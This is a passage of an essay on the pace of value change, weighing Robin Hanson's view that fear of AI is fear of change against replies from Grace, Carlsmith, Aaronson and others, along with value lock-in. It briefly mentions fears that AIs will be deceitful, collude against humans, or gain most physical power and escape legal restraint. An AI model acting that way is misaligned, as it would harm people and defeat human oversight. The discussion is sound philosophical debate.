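|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Half of today's | 0.913 | 0.925 | 0.965 |
| Today's | 0.850 | 0.900 | 1.060 |
| Twice today's | 0.800 | 1.000 | 1.640 |

With moderate drift, today's pace is exactly right. With weak drift the best pace is twice today's, and with strong drift it is a little over a third of today's. So the mother could be right, but only if drift happened to be moderate. Even then she would not stay right, because the best pace would be half of today's once the society had got halfway to its reflective values.

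If changing values faster meant taking more steps of the same size, rather than larger steps, an intermediate pace would never be best. A society would do best to change as fast as possible if it was getting closer to its reflective values, and to stop changing if it was moving away from them.

### Hanson's challenge to people who fear AI

In 2023 Hanson recorded a series of conversations about the risks of AI, in which he argued that much of the fear of AI is really fear of future change. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, posted hers on LessWrong as *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, paraphrases that conversation and Hanson's conversations with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Hanson set out his own conclusions in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*.

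Hanson notes that anthropologists have found people can grow up with a very wide range of values, and that those values have changed enormously over time. He thinks the pace of cultural change roughly follows economic growth. According to Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson said that the economy now doubles about every 15 years, compared with every 1,000 years a few centuries ago and every quarter of a million years 20,000 years ago. He expects growth to speed up again. If it does, our descendants will come to have very different values even if nobody builds AI, and some may do so while we are still alive. They will also be richer and more powerful than we are, and might take what they want from us.

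These figures make it harder to be content with today's pace of change in values. If that pace has risen in step with economic growth, values now change dozens of times faster than they did a few centuries ago, and someone who thinks the pace is about right must explain why the right pace arrived in her lifetime. She would also show Nebel's other sign of bias if she learned that values were changing twice as fast as she had believed and then approved of the faster pace, since she would seem to be attached to whatever the pace happens to be. However, the contrast between Canada and Hong Kong showed that growth and values are only loosely linked.

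Hanson then asks why people should worry more about AI descendants than about human ones. Those who fear AI want it bound to present values far more tightly than anyone demands for children or companies. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, published in Quillette, he attributes this partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change, which grows because people know so little about future AIs. He calls the attitude "othering", meaning that people treat AIs as a hostile group because AIs are different.

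As evidence of partiality, Hanson points out that people who favour humans over AIs also tend to think that human values will change slowly, that arguments have guided past changes, and that AIs will be selfish, deceitful and quick to unite against us. He thinks this combination of beliefs would be puzzling unless partiality lay behind it. But the beliefs might also go together because one of them supports the others. Someone who thinks that biology limits how far human values can change, and that nothing similar limits AI values, has a reason to expect worse from AIs in several ways. Hanson accepts that beliefs about differences can cause partiality as well as result from it.

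A thought experiment would help to separate worry about the amount of change from partiality to humans. Suppose people compare two futures, one inhabited by biological humans and the other by AIs. Both populations are equally peaceful and equally capable of joy, and their values are equally far from ours. Someone who is indifferent between the futures is worried about the amount of change. Someone who still strongly prefers the human future is partial to humans, which might or might not be justified. Someone who denies that the two populations' values could be equally far from ours disagrees with Hanson about a fact, and most of the replies to him are of this kind.

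Hanson passes the reversal test, since he would rather have more change than less. He fears a "quiet" civilisation that coordinates worldwide to keep its descendants from changing, never leaves the solar system and slowly decays. He thinks most people in the past would have voted against the future if they had seen it clearly, and that we exist because they could not.

### Whether the important values have changed

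Grace doubted that human values had changed as much as Hanson claimed. According to Lantz, she distinguished values that serve as means, which change a lot, from core values, such as valuing happy experiences, which have changed little. Using broccoli as an example, she said she would not mind coming to enjoy different foods, but would not want to stop caring about having food she enjoys.

Hanson replied that people in ancient times cared much less about happiness than we do. He also doubted that people know which of their values are basic. A man may be unable to tell whether he wants profits so that others will like him or wants others to like him so that he can make profits. This is a fair point about self-knowledge, but it does not show that the man has no basic values.

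Hanson's other reply is more fundamental. Someone may not mind if a particular song dies out as long as people still like hip hop, or if hip hop dies out as long as people still like music, or if music dies out as long as people still enjoy something difficult and expressive. Hanson could see no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace answered that people have reason to preserve whatever they do value.

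How much values have changed depends on how specifically one defines them, and this matters for the reversal test. Nearly all values have changed since 1700 if they are as specific as a liking for particular songs, but almost none have if they are as general as "people enjoy things". Grace and Hanson could therefore agree on every historical fact and still disagree about how much values have changed. Anyone who says that the present pace of change is right, or that the future will be too strange, first needs to say how specific a kind of value they mean.

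Some changes would be large at any level. Grace said she would see no worth in a world where nothing happened except that a number in a ledger grew, with nobody to experience anything. Hanson suggested that makers could cheaply give AIs experiences if customers wanted them to. Grace was not sure that this was feasible, or that buyers would think about the long-term ethical consequences. They disagreed here about whether the future would contain anybody whose life could go well, which matters by most standards and is a separate question from how fast values should change.

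### Whether most changes are bad

Mowshowitz argued that most possible rearrangements of the world's atoms would make it worse. A random change in values would probably be bad too, but nobody chooses future values at random. Aaronson remarked that what matters is the values of the AIs people are likely to build. Hanson expects those AIs to resemble humans at first, because companies will design them to fit human jobs and roles.

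Mowshowitz told Hanson that he would be mostly fine with a civilisation that spread across the galaxy with the values of China in 2000 BC, so he was not defending present values in particular. He also thought that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian, after the first shock, would see much good in our world and on reflection accept most of our values. Hanson listed changes that might bother such a visitor, including our neglect of the gods, our disrespect for elders and our promiscuity. Mowshowitz answered that many of the old attitudes were means to prosperity and order. He said that people worshipped Apollo largely for practical reasons, and might stop if they learned that worship had no practical benefit.

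A person who would accept the values of ancient China cannot easily be accused of thinking his own values are the best in history. His view resembles the wish to keep future values within a broad band, but he centres the band on humanity rather than the present. He still has to explain why the band ends where it does. Mowshowitz explains that physical, biological humans adapt to their circumstances in ways he finds broadly acceptable, and that he has no such assurance about AIs.

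Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, accepts more of Hanson's argument. In response to the common worry that AI will cause humanity to lose control of its future, he says that humanity has never had such control. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that states, slavery and epidemic disease would spread. He thinks no generation really gets to choose the future as long as competition is strong or drift is substantial. He also believes that technology has driven long-run change more than changing values have. His rough guess is that if technology and the economy had stood still after 10,000 BC, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed from its predecessor of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did.

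Even so, Garfinkel thinks AI deserves special concern, because human biology gives people at least a strong bias towards certain values, which an AI need not share. He allows that we may have no less freedom to choose the outcome than people had in the past, but the AI revolution could still turn out worse by our values than farming did by the values of hunter-gatherers. This seems a better reply to Hanson than the complaint about lost control, because it holds even though nobody was in control before.

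Aaronson put more weight on speed. He thought people could accept a change of 1% per generation, even if it eventually led somewhere very different, but not an abrupt takeover, partly because they would have so little chance to influence what replaced them. If each generation kept 99% of the values it inherited, half of ours would be gone after about 70 generations, or roughly two thousand years. Hanson warns that an economy dominated by AI could fit thousands of years of change into one lifetime. The total change might be the same in both cases, so people who mind only the fast one are objecting to its pace. That objection is reasonable, because fast change is more disruptive and leaves less time to notice mistakes.

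Hanson also offered a theory of why people feel partial to humans. Favouring one's family or region tends to spread one's own genes or customs, so we would expect evolution to produce that kind of loyalty. Favouring people on Earth over people who settle in space does not, because the settlers would carry the same genes and customs. Hanson puts the preference for biological minds in this second group and suggests that people should trust it less. Aaronson answered that we cannot learn from evolution which partialities we ought to have. He seems right, since racism is wrong even if it spreads a group's genes very effectively, and a love of wilderness can be worth having even if it spreads nobody's genes.

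### If drift would be so bad, why allow it?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, reconstructs Hanson's argument in three steps. First, people fear AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Second, neither belief is true. Third, the extra fear is therefore arbitrary partiality towards one's own group.

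Carlsmith thinks the second step requires both that AIs will be more like us than people fear and that future humans will be less like us than people hope. He finds the first claim under-argued. An AI trained to do useful work need not have values like ours, and the laws that now protect people may not hold if AIs have most of the physical power. Hanson puts great trust in those laws, arguing in Quillette that people refrain from robbing one another mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and that the same incentives would restrain AIs.

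The second claim interests Carlsmith more. If Hanson is right that human values would drift until our descendants created a world that we would find worthless, even on reflection, a person who cares whether the future is good has a reason to exert *more* control over it. The worry about AI would then extend to human descendants rather than go away.

People often answer that we should be glad the ancient Greeks did not force their values on us. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone is glad that the process that created them did not aim to create someone with different values. If we brought about a future full of beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they would be glad too. He proposes asking instead whether the Greeks, after reflection, would be glad that they had not made our values more Greek. If Aristotle could be brought to see that slavery is wrong, then preventing its abolition would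 have been a mistake by his own standards.

Hanson can make little use of this answer, because he thinks reason has had only a modest influence on values. If the Greeks would have remained horrified even after reflection, we can take no comfort from their example. We would be imitating people who allowed a change that they had good reason, by their own standards, to prevent.

Carlsmith says that people can control future values without locking in present ones, because they can leave room for any progress they would endorse on reflection. They can also do so without brainwashing anybody. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that would create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. Somebody diverts it towards a button that creates Bill, who cares about moral duties. Sally never exists, so nobody has tampered with her mind. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about choosing what later people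 will care about, and thinks that people who worry about AI should take this unease seriously.

Hanson's best defence is that he does not judge the future mainly by how closely it matches present values. Mowshowitz asked him how badly AI descendants would have to behave before he wished that nobody had built them. According to Lantz, Hanson answered that wishing this would mean preferring a future in which humanity lived for some more years and then died out. He found such judgements very hard to make. A universe of endless uniformity would disappoint him, but he hoped for complexity. He identified with our descendants as a grandfather might with his grandchildren, even while letting them spend their inheritance in ways he dislikes. This standard is coherent, but people who do not share it have no reason to accept the drift in values that he accepts.

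A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* argued that even if engineers made AIs as trustworthy as decent people, society's values would keep drifting, and faster than before, so solving AI alignment would not solve the problem of drift. The commenter hoped that people might learn to judge particular changes in values before allowing many more. If humanity has a billion years left, waiting a thousand years while they learned would use only a millionth of that time.

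Hanson doubts that waiting would teach us much. He said that if people in 1960 had spent twenty years thinking about computers before building any more, they would have learned little, because people learn about such things by making them. Waiting would also require an authority to stop everyone else from going ahead, and an authority with that much power might not give it up after a thousand years.

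### Hanson's later worry about cultural drift

Hanson has since become alarmed about change himself. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* outlines a 2024 talk in which he said he was scared by what he called a really big fundamental problem. He thinks competition between species has mattered more than evolution within each species, and that the same is true of cultures. If one of many cultures adopts a ruinous custom, it shrinks or copies its neighbours, and the rest carry on.

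*Our Big Oops* argues that this safeguard has largely gone. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and those merged into a single worldwide elite culture. Because of health, wealth and peace, cultures now rarely die. Admired activists also push for large changes that have little to do with what helps a culture survive. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Ivan summarizes the worry as "humanity's superpower is cultural evolution, and we broke it".

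Suppose each culture has a 1% chance per century of adopting a custom that would eventually destroy it. Among a thousand separate cultures, about ten would adopt one in the first century, and the others could learn from their fate. A single world culture would probably avoid such a custom in the first century, but it would have about a 40% chance of adopting one over fifty centuries. It would have no other cultures to copy, and none could replace it if it died out.

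The world may be less uniform than in this picture, since values diverge between countries in the World Values Survey. Ideas can also fail without anybody dying. People drop a custom when they see that it conflicts with other things they want, so a single culture may correct some of its mistakes from within. Hanson would presumably reply that people notice quick, local harms much more easily than slow, widespread ones, such as a birth rate that falls a little in each generation.

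In 2023 Hanson urged people to let their descendants become strange, and a year later he was warning them about changing values. Despite the apparent contradiction, he has judged by much the same standard throughout, which is whether our descendants will adapt, grow and flourish in their circumstances. Lantz reports that Hanson said his most confident prediction was that they would be adaptive. In his later argument, Hanson no longer has that confidence, at least about the present culture.

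Hanson's two positions also share a dislike of worldwide uniformity, which a global authority would deliberately impose by stopping change and which a global elite culture produces by accident. He still does not defend present values, because he suspects that many of them are damaged. He would like selection to correct them again, preferably without the suffering it used to involve. He writes in *Overcoming Bias* that civilisations may go on rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation.

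Still, his new worry lends some support to the people he had criticised. They feared that AI values would drift with nothing to keep them on course, and he now thinks human values are drifting this way. He can no longer treat such a fear as merely a dislike of strangers. His standard is also open to dispute, because the values that selection favours may not be good.

### Fixing values for good

Lock-in means that values stop changing permanently. Past rulers who wanted this died, lost wars or had heirs with other ideas. Hanson adds that places that refused to change usually lost out to places that changed, so only someone who controlled the whole world could safely keep values fixed. Advanced AI might remove some of these obstacles, since an AI need not age or have heirs. Some researchers argue that institutions designed to preserve values might last for millions or even trillions of years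 if enough of the world's powers agreed to set them up and defend them against outside threats.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues for keeping options open. He reasons that every earlier generation held some values that now seem terrible, so ours probably does too, and locking in present values would make those mistakes permanent. He wants a world that keeps exploring, with many different societies, free argument between them and freedom to move from one to another. Free argument and movement are meant to help better values win, so his position differs from being content with drift.

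There is also a case for making a few values permanent. Hardly anyone thinks a constitution should leave later generations free to bring back slavery if they want it. MacAskill himself recognises the paradox that people may have to lock in some institutions, such as those that protect free debate, to prevent a worse lock-in of one group's values. Mowshowitz likewise thought that if later societies will inherit some of our choices, we should consider which ones to make permanent.

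The case for locking in a value depends on how sure people are that it is good. Suppose that wrongly losing a good value does as much harm as wrongly keeping a bad one, and that later people have a 50% chance of correcting a bad value if it isn't locked in. If we are 99% sure that a value is good, locking it in is better if the chance of later people mistakenly abandoning it is above about 0.5%. If we are only 60% sure, that chance would have to be above 33%. The case for locking in the ban on slavery is therefore much stronger than the case for locking in the present balance between honesty and tact, which we are less sure about.

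People can be 99% sure and wrong. Many slaveholders would have been about that sure that slavery was just, and a constitution that let each generation entrench whatever it felt sure of would have entrenched slavery too. This favours protecting rules that help people find mistakes, such as freedom of speech, over protecting conclusions. In Quillette, Hanson allows that a world power that permitted only widely approved changes may be worth considering. Such a power would probably have blocked many reforms in their early years, since few began with wide approval.

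Values might become locked in without a ruler or constitution imposing them. AI systems learn from what people have written, people adopt some of what the systems write, and later systems learn from those people. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could entrench people's existing beliefs and values. They tested this with simulations and records of how people used OpenAI's GPT models, and found sudden, lasting falls in diversity after new versions came out, which is consistent with such a loop. But the users and their purposes may also have changed when new versions appeared, and people can write about a narrower range of things without any change in what they care about. The findings make the danger more credible, but do not show that anyone's values have stopped changing.

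In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, MacAskill discusses how much AI systems should nudge people towards virtue, and favours giving the systems broadly prosocial drives over having them promote a particular moral view. Such systems could help users reflect on their own values and consider the consequences for others. This would speed up guided change instead of freezing present opinion. But somebody would still have to decide what counts as good reflection, and if a system helped a billion people reflect in the same way, they might end up thinking more alike.

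Companies that build AI systems are in much the same position as the parents in Bostrom and Ord's example. They cannot avoid influencing their users' values, because even a system that never questions those values affects them by leaving them as they are. A company that would refuse to give its systems either more or less influence over what people care about should be able to explain what is so good about the current amount.
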